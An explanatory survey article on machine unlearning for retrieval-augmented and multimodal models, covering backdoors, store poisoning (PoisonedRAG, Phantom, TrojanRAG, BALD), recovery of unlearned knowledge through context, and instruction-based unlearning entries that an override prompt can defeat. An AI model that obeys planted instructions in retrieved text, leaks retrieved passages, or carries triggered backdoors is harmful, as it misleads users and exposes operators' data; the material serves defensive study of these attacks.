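# Unlearning in Retrieval-Augmented and Multimodal AI Models

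## How these systems work and what can be removed from them

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, trace the demand for it to privacy law, copyright and licensing disputes, and companies' own rules about what data they may use. Retraining the model without the data would meet all these demands, but is usually too expensive for a large model.

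The standard case in unlearning is a single model whose knowledge is entirely in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Many systems in use have a second source of knowledge. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches an external collection for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the input from which a language model writes its answer. If the model is multimodal, meaning it takes images as well as text, the collection may also hold images. Unwanted content can be in the weights, in the collection or partly in both, and changing the weights leaves the collection unchanged.

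Suppose employees can ask questions of an assistant that searches their company's internal documents. The travel policy sets a limit of 400 euros per trip, but when an employee asks for the limit, the assistant answers 900. This error can have quite different causes, and understanding them requires knowing how the assistant produces an answer.

### From the question to the answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name RAG and the basic design in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Before the system answered any questions, they cut a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and ran each one through a document encoder, a neural network that turns a text into a vector (its embedding). An index holds these vectors and lets a search find the closest ones quickly, though it occasionally misses some.

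When a question comes in, a query encoder turns it into a vector of the same length. The inner product of the two vectors is the passage's score: the larger it is, the better the passage fits the question, by the standard that the encoders learned in training. The system keeps the k passages with the highest scores, hence "top-k retrieval"; Lewis and colleagues trained with a k of 5 or 10. A language model, the generator, then receives the question together with the passages and writes the answer. All this fits in one line:

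y = G(q, R(q, D))

Here q is the question or query, D the retrieval store, R the retriever, G the generator and y the answer. With E for the encoding step and sim for the score, the retriever is

R(q, D) = the k items d in D with the largest sim(E(q), E(d))

*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on RAG and defences against them, uses nearly the same notation but adds an input to the generator for the operator's instructions. The instructions, the question and the retrieved items make up the context, which is everything the generator receives for one answer.

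In one variant of the original system the generator did not read all k passages at once. It computed a probability for the answer from each passage separately, and the system added these up, weighted by the retriever's probability for each passage:

p(y | q) ≈ Σ p_R(d | q) · p_G(y | q, d), summed over the k retrieved passages d

More recent pipelines, such as the one in *When Machine Unlearning Meets Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), use a template to join the retrieved content and the question into a single prompt. The product in the older formula is still a useful way to think about a harmful passage, because such a passage works only if the retriever picks it for the question and the generator then follows it.

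D is text data that a person can read and edit. G consists of weights, so nobody can delete a sentence from it the way they could from a document. R consists of encoders, which are also weights, and an index, which is a file of vectors that the encoders produced.

Lewis and colleagues tested whether changing the index changes a system's answers. They built one index from a December 2016 copy of Wikipedia and another from a December 2018 copy, then asked who held 82 world leadership posts that had changed holders between those dates. With the matching index, the system correctly named 70 per cent of the 2016 leaders and 68 per cent of the 2018 leaders. With the other year's index, it named only 12 per cent of the 2016 leaders and 4 per cent of the 2018 leaders. They did not retrain the model between runs, so replacing the index can be enough to change the answer.

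Deleting a document from the retrieval index is not always enough to remove its information from the system. On Natural Questions, a standard question-answering test, the system built by Lewis and colleagues answered correctly in 11.8 per cent of the cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer. Some of those answers may rest on clues in the passages. But when the researchers gave the generator's base model only the words "The Sun", with no passage, it completed the title of Hemingway's novel *The Sun Also Rises*, which must therefore have been stored in its weights.

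### Images in the store and in the model

*CrossModalQA* (2026), a test set for questions that need both text and image evidence, describes a multimodal store as one that can hold text passages, standalone images, and images paired with text. The retriever then has to compare items of different kinds. *MKG-RAG-Bench* (2026), another test set, groups retrievers by how they handle this. Some ignore the images and search only the text. Others use a separate model to describe every image in words, then search the descriptions. A third group places texts and images in one shared vector space. With any of these methods, a reranker (a slower and more exact model) may reorder the shortlist before the generator receives it.

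The shared space usually comes from an image-text encoder such as CLIP, which is trained to place an image and its matching text close together. *mRAG* (2025) compared design choices for multimodal RAG and chose a large encoder of this type as its default retriever. Adding a machine-written caption to the query image raised the rate at which the right item ranked first by 1 per cent, but adding captions to the stored items as well made retrieval much worse. Any captions that a store does keep are additional text about its images, written by another model.

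The generator is a language model, which takes in vectors that stand for pieces of words, so images must be converted into similar vectors. LLaVA, the open model that *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced, does this in two steps. An image encoder g, taken from CLIP, turns the image X into a grid of feature vectors, Z = g(X). A projection W then maps these to vectors of the same length as the language model's word embeddings, H = W·Z. The language model processes H as if it were extra words in front of the text. W was at first a single linear layer; *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a textbook-style account, describes it as a small network of several layers. In multimodal RAG, every retrieved image enters the context in this form, next to its caption if it has one.

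Training changes only some of these parts. According to *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025), the first stage adjusts only the projection, using images paired with text, and the second adjusts the projection and the language model, using images with questions and answers. Neither stage changes the image encoder, so the finished model inherits whatever the encoder learned in earlier training. If the retriever uses the same encoder, a flaw in it can affect both the retriever and the model.

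| Part of the system | Data or weights | Where its content comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Stored documents and images | Data | Whoever can write to the store |
| Captions and summaries | Data | A model that someone ran over the stored items |
| Embeddings and index | Data | The retriever's encoders, applied to the stored items |
| Query encoder, document encoder, reranker | Weights | Training of the retriever |
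| Image encoder in the generator | Weights | An earlier model such as CLIP, often unchanged |
| Projection and language model | Weights | Pre-training and fine-tuning |
| Context | Data, for one answer only | Instructions, question and retrieved items |

### What counts as unlearning

Let T be the training set. The forget set F is the part of T whose influence has to go, and the retain set, T without F, is everything whose influence should stay. Write A for the training procedure and U for the unlearning procedure. Yoon and colleagues define exact unlearning by the requirement that, for every T and F,

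U(A(T), F) has the same probability distribution as A(T without F)

The comparison is between distributions because training is random. Two runs on the same data produce different weights, so it would be wrong to require a match with one particular retrained model.

Exact unlearning is rarely attainable for large models. Approximate unlearning permits a gap: one fixes a measure of distance and a tolerance τ, and the distance between the two distributions may not exceed τ. A popular version borrows its form from differential privacy, a mathematical account of how far a single record may influence a result. For every set S of possible outcomes it demands

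Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model in S] + δ

and the same inequality with the two models exchanged. If ε and δ are both zero, this is exact unlearning again. One may measure the distance on the weights or on the outputs. The yardstick in either case is the model that somebody would have got by retraining without F.

*Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (Sarwar, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) extends the definition to models that take several kinds of input. The training set in this version consists of image-text pairs, and the forget set can be as small as one pair, such as a private person's face and name. The association between the face and the name may be spread across the vision encoder, the text encoder and the layers that combine their outputs, and editing any of these shared parts can disturb unrelated behaviour.

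Researchers disagree about what counts as unlearning. Wang and colleagues use "behavioral unlearning" for interventions that change a system's answers about the target but not its other answers. By that definition, editing a RAG store counts, even though the model's weights stay the same. Yoon and colleagues would call this output control. They object that a model's silence about F is weak evidence of unlearning. A model retrained without F might still give a partly correct answer to a question about F, so a model that refuses every such question scores perfectly on a test of silence but behaves unlike the retrained one. The narrower usage is also more convenient for RAG because it reserves "unlearning" for changes to a trained model and leaves "deletion" and "editing" for changes to the store. A wrong travel limit may call for either kind of change.

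### Poisoning, backdoors and two measures

Poisoning means that an attacker places an item where the system will use it, to change the system's answers. The item may be a document or image in the store, or an example in the training data of the retriever or the generator. A backdoor is a behaviour trained into the weights that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger can be a word, phrase, topic or image pattern. Poisoned training examples are the usual way to install a backdoor.

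*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a harmless example of a backdoor. A small language model learns to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. But in a fraction of the training examples, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" precedes the question, and the target answer agrees with the user, right or wrong. After training, the model tells a user who believes that Quito is the capital of Peru that the answer is Lima, unless "Quartz ledger:" precedes the question, in which case it answers Quito. The model's ordinary behaviour doesn't reveal the phrase, so anyone trying to find it by testing would have to guess it.

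The attack success rate is the share of attack test inputs that produce the attacker's result, and clean accuracy is the share of inputs without trigger or poison that get a correct answer. An effective backdoor brings the attack success rate close to 1 and leaves clean accuracy unchanged, at about 0.88 in Khilar's models. To test the travel assistant, one might ask about the limit in 50 wordings, each with the trigger present. If 45 of the answers are 900, the attack success rate is 90 per cent. One would measure clean accuracy on separate questions about leave, expenses and the travel limit, all without the trigger. Judging a repair requires both figures, since an assistant that refuses to answer anything has an attack success rate of zero.

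### Four causes of the same wrong answer

**(a) The false claim is in a stored item, not in the weights.** Somebody has uploaded a page headed "Travel policy, current version" that puts the limit at 900 euros. The retriever finds the page because it fits the question, and the generator repeats the limit given there. Both networks work as intended. The company has to change the store D. Replacing the generator wouldn't help, because the new one would receive the same page.

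Instead of a plain false statement, the item could be a photograph of a forged notice, or a document that instructs the model to answer 900, which is an indirect prompt injection. Tran and colleagues also describe documents that an attacker designs so that they are retrieved only when the query contains a certain phrase. They class these as "test-time" backdoors, and the behaviour does look like a backdoor from the outside. But these are not backdoors in the sense used here, because the attacker has changed no weights, and the remedy is again to change what is in the store.

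**(b) The generator's weights hold a backdoor, and a retrieved item contains the trigger.** Suppose an attacker secretly added examples to the generator's fine-tuning data that pair passages containing "spring edition" with the answer 900. Every document in the company's store is correct, including a staff newsletter that contains the words "spring edition" and gives the limit as 400. When the retriever fetches the newsletter, the generator answers 900 despite the text in its context. Tran and colleagues cite an attack of this type, BALD, in which the trigger is in the retrieved evidence. With images, the trigger can be a visual pattern, and the backdoor may then be in the image encoder.

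The weights of G have to change, because deleting the newsletter would stop the wrong answer only until another document with the same two words arrived. The forget set, as defined above, is the collection of poisoned fine-tuning examples. The company may have found only some of them, and removing the effect of all of them when only some are known is called corrective unlearning.

**(c) The retriever's weights hold the backdoor.** The store contains a genuine rule that allows 900 euros for intercontinental trips. An attacker has trained the query encoder to place any question with the words "quick check" next to that rule in the vector space. When an employee travelling to the next city asks for a quick check of the limit, the generator receives the intercontinental rule and answers 900 euros. D contains no false statement and G has no fault, so the weights of R have to change. Tran and colleagues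 describe an attack called TrojanRAG, in which the triggered query retrieves evidence that the attacker controls. In that version, a planted item would also have to be deleted from the store.

Any change to a retriever's document encoder makes the stored vectors out of date, so every document embedding has to be computed again. Lewis and colleagues therefore trained only the query encoder. If the fault is in the query encoder, a repair can in principle keep the existing index.

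**(d) The weights have unlearned a fact, and the context supplies it again.** Until last year the limit was 900 euros, and the generator had learned this from an old handbook. The company ran an unlearning procedure with the handbook as the forget set. Even if the procedure worked perfectly, the assistant still answers 900, because the retriever fetches an old email in the store that mentions that figure. Wang and colleagues call this return of forgotten knowledge through the context "un-unlearning" and list it among the weaknesses of existing methods.

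This can happen even after exact unlearning. A generator retrained from scratch without the handbook could still read the email and give the same answer, so bringing the weights closer to the retrained model would not help. The fix has to change either the store or the selection of what reaches the context. Because case (d) has no attacker, the figure to track is how often the system reveals the forgotten fact when asked about it. A search of the store for malicious items could easily miss the email, because it was true when it was written.

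## How context can restore or suppress what a model has unlearned

In case (d) of the travel example, an old email supplied a figure that the generator had unlearned. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that a user can deliberately cause the same result, even when no single document contains the missing fact. They introduced the term ununlearning for this, and it also covers knowledge the model never had.

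### The tiger and the zebra

The argument has two premises. The first is that language models can learn in context, so they can perform a task that the prompt describes even if their training data never contained it. The second is that much knowledge is made up of simpler knowledge. Shumailov and colleagues call the simplest facts axioms and whatever a model can derive from them theorems.

Their example has six axioms: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. An animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat. A big, striped cat is a tiger. Anything big and striped that gallops is a zebra. Suppose a developer wants the model never to reason about tigers and removes that concept perfectly. The model still has "cat", which is a permitted topic, and "big" and "striped", which it needs for zebras. A user can then restore the concept by writing that a tiger is a big, striped cat. The developer could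 prevent this by also removing "striped", but then the model could no longer deal with zebras.

With M for the original model and M′ for the unlearned one, the claim is that for an input x about the removed topic there is a prompt such that

M′(prompt + x) ≈ M(x)

This applies to exact unlearning too. A model retrained without any tiger data would still have the concepts "cat", "big" and "striped", so the user's definition would work on it just as well. Exact unlearning can at best match that retrained model, so a better unlearning algorithm doesn't solve the problem. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also have to filter what goes into a model and what comes out. They don't expect the filters to be perfect, because whether a request is harmful often depends on its context. Training a model to refuse certain topics also has weaknesses. The developer has to foresee the harmful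 uses, and a malicious user can learn from a refusal which recipes are worth pursuing.

All of this concerns what the paper calls content regulation, where a developer wants a model to be unable to do something, such as help with biological weapons. The paper leaves out privacy, the original purpose of unlearning. That seems right, because a private fact, such as a stranger's phone number, usually can't be derived from other knowledge. A user who wants the model to repeat the number has to supply it first, and learns nothing from the answer. A user asking about a weapon, however, may supply a harmless-looking definition and learn something new.

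### Showing examples and supplying the missing text

*UnUnlearning* reports no experiments, and one later result appears to refute it. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) applied 100 successive unlearning requests to Yi-6B, an open language model, using scientific abstracts and program code as the data. They used gradient ascent, which changes the weights to raise the model's error on the forget set. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.90 per cent to zero. When the researchers then put five examples from the forget set in front of each test input, accuracy rose to only 0.01 per cent.

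But by then the model was barely usable. Xu and colleagues call its state "catastrophic", meaning that performance collapsed on the retain set as well as the forget set. At a slightly lower learning rate and with the same number of requests, gradient ascent cut accuracy on the retain set from 65.5 to 6.2 per cent, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 39.6 per cent to zero. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test with five options, the model scored 19.6 per cent, about what guessing would give. A model this damaged can't use any context, so its failure with the five examples is no evidence against ununlearning. A better candidate for testing ununlearning is the same study's model trained with negative preference optimisation (NPO), a milder method that penalises outputs that match the forget set. At that learning rate, NPO lowered forget-set accuracy to 50.1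 per cent but left scores of 72.9 per cent on CommonsenseQA and 37.5 per cent on GSM8K.

The collapsed model had not lost the knowledge either. Fine-tuning it on the forget set brought accuracy back to 78.21 per cent, and in a companion test, fine-tuning on the same amount of unrelated data brought it back to 65.66 per cent. Unrelated data can hardly have taught the model the missing content, so much of that content must still have been in the weights, though no prompt could retrieve it.

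Also, if the model has lost one paper's abstract, five examples taken from other papers' abstracts show it what kind of text is wanted but don't supply the missing abstract. Ununlearning requires a context that contains the missing fact or the parts from which the model can build it.

A model can sometimes recover an unlearned answer even when the prompt supplies none of the missing knowledge. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that emphasising the right keywords in a question was enough to recover some "unlearned" answers. This is a sign of incomplete removal, since the answers can only have come from the weights. A clean test of ununlearning needs a model that no longer holds the knowledge and a document that supplies it.

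O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, after filtering out documents that their software flagged as related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed 8 to 10 per cent of the training documents. Filtering produces the kind of model that exact unlearning has to match, although it is not itself unlearning because it doesn't remove anything from a finished model.

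The researchers then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions about 1,000 abstracts of biology papers. Each question had to be answerable from memory by an expert, hard for a layperson, and trivial with the abstract at hand. The tested model received only the question in the "closed-book" version, and both the question and the abstract in the "open-book" version. The filtered models did well on the open-book questions. These models had resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, but a single abstract in the context was enough to bypass the filtering for the question it answered.

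The experiment confirms the simple form of the argument, in which the user supplies the missing fact. It doesn't test the tiger form, in which the model must assemble a forbidden concept from permitted parts, and that form matters more for safety. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, a person who can find such documents by searching could also read them without a model's help.

They also tried circuit breaking, a method that acts on a finished model. It trains small additional weight matrices to keep the model's internal activations unchanged on harmless text and to make them orthogonal to their original values on harmful text, which scrambles the processing of that text. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering the open-book questions correctly, even though the prompt contained the answer. The model that departed further from the retrained ideal was therefore more resistant,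 whereas Shumailov and colleagues expected imperfect unlearning to make the problem worse than exact unlearning does.

However, that resistance is fragile. When O'Brien and colleagues used circuit breaking alone, fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly wore it down. All the defences failed, including the combination of filtering and circuit breaking, when they fine-tuned their models on biothreat text and then gave them the abstracts. An attacker can both fine-tune a model and give it the abstracts if its weights are available to download.

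### Forgetting a fact and still using it

A company whose assistant reads internal documents would see the same resistance as a defect. Suppose the travel limit goes back up to 900 euros and somebody uploads the new policy. The generator has unlearned the old handbook, but it should still be able to answer 900 from the new page.

Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, tested whether unlearned models can still use forgotten information when it is supplied in the prompt. They used two open models, Gemma-2B-IT and Qwen3-8B, and TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors who cannot have appeared in the models' earlier training data. The forget set was 5 per cent of the TOFU data. After unlearning, the researchers asked the models questions about the forgotten authors, both with and without a passage containing the answer.

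All six unlearning methods in the study made the model worse at using the supplied passage. Gemma's performance with the passage fell by 15.5 to 100 per cent from its level before unlearning. In one example, the passage stated that the author Hina Ameen grew up in Karachi, but the model unlearned with NPO answered Tokyo. After RMU, which pushes the model's activations on forget-set text towards random targets, the model replied with a string of meaningless syllables. Unlike Xu and colleagues' collapsed model, the RMU model still answered other questions about as well as the other unlearned models, so the damage was specific to the forgotten material.

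This is a failure of unlearning when judged against a retrained model, which would never have seen the author's profile but could still read the passage. Peng and colleagues trace the failure to the training objective. Most methods raise the loss on the forget set and keep the loss on the retain set low. This objective does not distinguish recalling a fact from reading it, so the penalty on the forgotten words also affects the model when those words are in its context.

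Their remedy is to add a third term. With w for the weights, F for the forget set and T for the full training set, training minimises

J(w) = −λ_f · L_f(F, w) + λ_r · L_r(T without F, w) + λ_c · C(w)

The minus sign makes training increase the loss on the forget set. The three λ values set how much each term counts. The new term C compares the model under training with a frozen copy of the original:

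C(w) = average over F of KL( p_w(· | q, c) ‖ p_0(· | q, c) )

Here q is a question about a forgotten fact and c is a passage that contains the answer. p_w is the current model's probability distribution over possible outputs, and p_0 is the original model's. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. The term therefore preserves the original model's behaviour when the passage is present, while still allowing the first term to change the behaviour when it is absent. Training with this term requires the forget set and a matching passage for each question, but no newly written model answers.

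Peng and colleagues added the term to NPO, RMU and UNDIAL, which trains the model towards altered output probabilities for the forget set. Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 1. Each cell in the table shows the score for the plain method, followed by the score with the added term. Lower scores are better in the column without the passage, and higher scores are better in the other two.

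| Model | Method | Forgotten facts, no passage | Forgotten facts, with passage | Utility on other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | NPO | 0.19 → 0.25 | 0.81 → 0.98 | 0.57 → 0.57 |
| Gemma-2B-IT | RMU | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 0.99 | 0.60 → 0.57 |
| Gemma-2B-IT | UNDIAL | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.82 → 0.98 | 0.54 → 0.55 |
| Qwen3-8B | NPO | 0.14 → 0.20 | 0.84 → 0.95 | 0.60 → 0.61 |
| Qwen3-8B | RMU | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.05 → 0.97 | 0.59 → 0.57 |
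| Qwen3-8B | UNDIAL | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.97 → 0.98 | 0.60 → 0.61 |

RMU gains the most by far, and still reveals almost nothing without the passage. NPO also gains, but its forgetting weakens. Its score for forgotten answers rises from 0.14 to 0.20, an increase of about two fifths, though Peng and colleagues call the change marginal.

In the main test, the passage gave the answer word for word, which made the task easier than most retrieval. The researchers also hid the evidence in longer, noisy paragraphs and mixed it with conflicting statements. Scores fell, but the models trained with the third term stayed well ahead of the others. Retrieval over long contexts or several documents has not been tested, nor have models with more than 8 billion parameters.

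Peng and colleagues restrict their proposal to "benign but protected" content, such as book chapters or a user's own records. The aim makes sense for this kind of data, because a personnel officer who asks for a summary of a file she is allowed to read learns nothing improper from a correct summary. The model must stop acting as a source of the data for everyone else. Access rules must then determine which documents reach which user, and deleting a document from the store remains a separate task.

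The same training would be a mistake for hazardous knowledge, because it would restore the ability the developer wanted to remove. The goal there is to resist supplied documents, and circuit breaking or a filter on the context comes closer to achieving it. O'Brien and colleagues do see one use for a model that lacks dangerous knowledge but can understand it in supplied documents. A company hosting such a model could connect it to a database of dual-use research for trusted users only. This works as long as the company controls what enters the context.

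### Entries that tell the model to withhold a topic

Context can also suppress an answer. In Wang and colleagues' RAG-based unlearning, the operator leaves the model unchanged and adds entries to the retrieval store that instruct the generator not to discuss a topic.

Each entry has two parts. The retrieval component is text that resembles the questions users might ask, so that the retriever finds the entry. The constraint component is an instruction. For the topic Harry Potter, the retrieval component describes the novels and their author, and the constraint component prohibits any content about the characters, plots, places and so on. The operator can generate both parts automatically. The model that is to "forget" the topic describes it from several angles, five by default, and each description becomes a separate entry. Another language model drafts the instruction, and the operator checks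 that the model that is to "forget" the topic refuses to answer with the instruction in its context. If it doesn't, the drafting model writes another instruction, up to a fixed number of attempts.

The main test used 100 topics from Wikipedia with five questions each. GPT-4o served as the retriever and judged whether each answer counted as forgetting. The success rate was 99.2 per cent with GPT-4o as the generator, 99.5 per cent with Gemini and 99.8 per cent with Llama-2-7b-chat, on which gradient ascent reached 35.9 per cent. The rate was at least 97.6 per cent for GPT-4o mini, GPT-4, Llama-2-13b-chat, Vicuna-7B and PaLM 2. Wang and colleagues also tried the method on the image generator DALL·E 3. After they added entries for tomatoes and cola, its pictures no longer contained them.

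Preparing the entries for five topics took about a minute, compared with 79 minutes for gradient ascent. Scores on general knowledge tests did not change. The method also works when customers can use a model only through an interface and cannot change its weights.

For these figures, the judge compared the answers before and after unlearning and decided whether the topic had been forgotten, so a polite refusal counts as forgetting. Yoon and colleagues' objection to treating silence as unlearning therefore applies in full. Wang and colleagues also report a test of ununlearning, in which success stayed at 97 per cent or more, but they only rephrased the questions, which does not supply the missing knowledge.

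Another of their measurements shows that such tests can mislead. Membership inference uses a model's word probabilities to judge whether a text was in its training data. Wang and colleagues set the threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of unseen texts. It then correctly flagged 4.1 per cent of the forget set before unlearning and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent afterwards, close to the 1 per cent expected from guessing. The weights were the same before and after, so the drop can only have come from the added text. Wang and colleagues read the drop as evidence that little memorisation remains, but elsewhere in the paper they say the model still retains the knowledge, and list this as a limitation.

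This protection therefore depends on the store, because the prompt template tells the model to answer directly if the retriever has found nothing. If somebody deletes an entry or the retriever misses it, the topic is unprotected. Wang and colleagues measured what each component of the entries contributes. The figures are averages over two kinds of target, general topics and individual training examples, with Llama-2-7b-chat as the generator.

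| What the entry contains | Retriever finds it | Model withholds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 98.6% | 5.2% |
| Instruction only | 19.4% | 22.5% |
| Both | 99.3% | 99.1% |

In the middle row, which approximates a store that has stopped delivering its entries, the model revealed more than three quarters of the answers. Retrievers less capable than GPT-4o did well in the tests. Contriever, a standard embedding model, found the right entry 97.6 per cent of the time, and the questions it missed did not name the topic.

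An attacker who can't change the store can try to override the instruction. Common jailbreak prompts had little effect, and unlearning still succeeded more than 87 per cent of the time. A more careful attack told the model to ignore the confidential instruction and quoted as much of the entry as the attacker had obtained. The model withheld about four in five answers when the attacker had none of the entry, but only about one in five when the attacker had all of it. Wang and colleagues consider such leaks unlikely where providers control access, but every question about the topic puts the entry into the context, and language models often repeat parts of their context when users ask them to.

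A further difficulty with personal data is that the store can hold a readable copy of what a person wanted removed. This happens when the target is a single training example, because the retrieval component is then the example itself. In the paper's illustration, the entry contains a person's name, home address and email address, followed by a request to keep them secret. Wang and colleagues raise this objection against an earlier method that puts altered examples in the prompt, but it also applies to their own. *Co-LMLM* (2026) describes the reverse arrangement, a model trained to keep facts in an external memory instead of its weights, so that deleting an entry is enough to unlearn the fact.

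RAG-based unlearning is better suited to copyright or regional content rules, where the operator wants to stop a hosted model from discussing something and nobody needs proof that the knowledge is gone. Even then, a retrieved entry that forbids a topic works like an indirect prompt injection, except that the operator wrote it. The method works only if the generator obeys instructions in retrieved text. If the operator trains the generator to ignore such instructions as a defence against attackers, the model can discuss the forbidden topics again, unless the system can distinguish the operator's entries from other people's.

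## How poisoned text and images enter through retrieval

An attacker who can write to the store can plant a wrong answer the same way the operator in Wang and colleagues' method plants an instruction. Such access is often easy to get. Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Phantom* that a store may include every file on a user's computer, where a spam email can deliver a document, or public web pages, such as Wikipedia articles, which anyone can edit. The attacker doesn't need to know what else the store contains.

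### The two conditions

Much of the later work builds on PoisonedRAG, an attack on text stores that Zou and colleagues published in 2024. The attacker chooses a question and a wrong answer in advance and adds several passages for that question. Tran and colleagues describe each passage as having two parts, one meant for the retriever and one for the generator. The two parts correspond to two conditions, which Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) state formally in *Poisoned-MRAG*. With p for the poisoned item and a* for the attacker's answer, they are:

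Retrieval condition: sim(E(q), E(p)) > sim(E(q), E(d)) for every clean item d in D

Generation condition: G(q, p) = a*

The forged page in the travel example meets both conditions. A catering invoice for 900 euros would fail the first. A genuine page on how to book trains might meet the first but would fail the second.

Liu and colleagues call both conditions necessary, but the first is stricter than an attack requires. If the retriever passes on three items, the poisoned one can rank third and still reach the generator. Its rank also depends on the rest of the store, so a forged page can go unretrieved for months until somebody deletes the genuine page that outranked it. The second condition can be too weak, because it assumes the generator reads the poisoned item alone, when it may also read correct ones.

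An attack can get its poisoned documents retrieved without making the model give the attacker's answer. In *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) reran seven text attacks using Natural Questions and MS MARCO, another standard question set. PoisonedRAG produced the attacker's answer for 84 per cent of the questions when the attacker could inspect the retriever's weights, and for 74 per cent when the attacker could not. AdvDecoding did even better at retrieval, with an F1 score of 0.99 out of 1 for finding the poisoned documents, but it produced the attacker's answer only 49 per cent of the time.

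### Documents that wait for a trigger

A PoisonedRAG passage targets one question that the attacker chose in advance. Chaudhari and colleagues designed a single document that works for any question containing a certain word or name, such as "LeBron James", regardless of the rest of the question. In the company's store, it might be a file that the retriever selects only when an employee mentions Lisbon. Questions about the limit for Madrid, or about the limit in general, would still get correct answers.

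The harmful content fits into a single passage, short enough for the retriever to return it whole. One part makes the passage similar to questions containing the trigger, another gets past the generator's safety training, and the last is a command. Chaudhari and colleagues tested commands that made the generator refuse to answer, give a biased opinion of a person or brand, or produce harmful content such as insults and threats. Others made it reveal the passages it had retrieved or misuse a connected tool. For example, an assistant that can send email could send those passages to the attacker. The experiments covered three retrievers, seven generators and thirteen triggers.

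Ordinary test questions miss the document because the attacker designs its first part to raise the passage's similarity to questions with the trigger and lower its similarity to questions without it. For an ordinary question, the document ranks far below the top k and never enters the context, so the system's answers and clean accuracy are the same as they would be without it.

Some arithmetic shows how little a larger test set helps. If a share f of all questions contains the trigger, then n randomly chosen test questions include at least one such question with probability

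1 − (1 − f)^n

Suppose one question in 10,000 mentions Lisbon, the trigger. A test of 1,000 questions would have only about a 10 per cent chance of including it. The assistant's users may ask 10,000 questions in a week, so they will probably encounter it soon. Because the wording around the trigger doesn't matter, varying names, places and products is a better test than rephrasing the same question many times.

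Searching the store for the trigger word is not a reliable way to find poisoned documents. Chaudhari and colleagues found that a passage that merely repeated the trigger never reached the top k results, so a poisoned document that does get retrieved need not repeat the word many times.

The researchers also tried the attack on a product in use, Nvidia's Chat with RTX, which answers questions about files on the user's own computer. Without knowing how the product was built, they got it to give biased opinions and reveal passages from the files. No real users were attacked, but the test shows that the method works on a system the researchers didn't build themselves.

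### Several attackers and one question

PoisonedRAG's high success rates come from tests in which only one attacker poisoned the store. Chen and colleagues argue that the questions most worth attacking, such as those about elections or rival products, attract several attackers who want different answers. The retriever returns only k items, so the attackers compete for those k places.

To measure this, Chen and colleagues simulated many rounds. In each round, a random group of two or more attacks targeted the same question, each with its own wrong answer. They repeated each round with every possible assignment of wrong answers to attacks, so that no attack gained from having a more plausible answer. The table compares the results with those for a single attacker.

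| Attack | Success alone | Success in competition | Retrieval F1 alone | Retrieval F1 in competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GASLITE | 87% | 58% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PoisonedRAG, with access to the retriever | 84% | 12% | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| PoisonedRAG, without access | 74% | 8% | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| AdvDecoding | 49% | 11% | 0.99 | 0.16 |
| CorpusPoison | 41% | 6% | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| ContentPoison | 36% | 1% | 0.45 | 0.01 |
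| GARAG | 7% | 1% | 0.63 | 0.02 |

PoisonedRAG fails mainly because its documents aren't retrieved. They nearly always reach the top k when they compete only with clean documents, but other attackers' documents usually push them out. Competition also changes which attack is stronger. AdvDecoding is 25 percentage points weaker than the version of PoisonedRAG without retriever access when each is used alone, but beats it when the two compete directly.

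Chen and colleagues summarise the contests with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise results into a ranking. Each attack i receives a strength θ_i, and the probability that attack i beats attack j is

P(i beats j) = e^θ_i / (e^θ_i + e^θ_j)

GASLITE has a strength of 1.69, compared with 0.11 for PoisonedRAG with retriever access, which gives GASLITE about an 83 per cent chance of beating PoisonedRAG. Their success rates alone differ by only three percentage points.

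Competition between attackers does not make a question safe, since one attack may fail because another succeeded. The failed attack's documents also stay in the store. If the operator deletes only the documents that caused the observed wrong answer, the next-ranked documents move up, and these may come from a different attacker who wants a different wrong answer.

### What the attacker wants

Tran and colleagues sort attacks on RAG by whether they damage accuracy, fairness or privacy. An attack on accuracy may target particular questions by planting misleading evidence, a document tied to a trigger, or an instruction to the generator. It may also be untargeted, like UniC-RAG, which plants a small set of texts meant to affect many different questions. In all these cases, the store contains planted material that the operator can delete.

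In BRRA, an attack on fairness that Tran and colleagues describe, the attacker first adds plausible but biased documents, then adds others made from the system's own biased answers. An operator who deletes only the first set leaves the second in place.

Many privacy attacks leave nothing to delete, because the attacker only sends questions designed to make the system repeat what it has retrieved, which puts the operator's own material at risk. The categories also overlap. Tran and colleagues list Phantom as an attack on accuracy, but its command to reveal retrieved passages is an attack on privacy.

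### Attacks on stores with images

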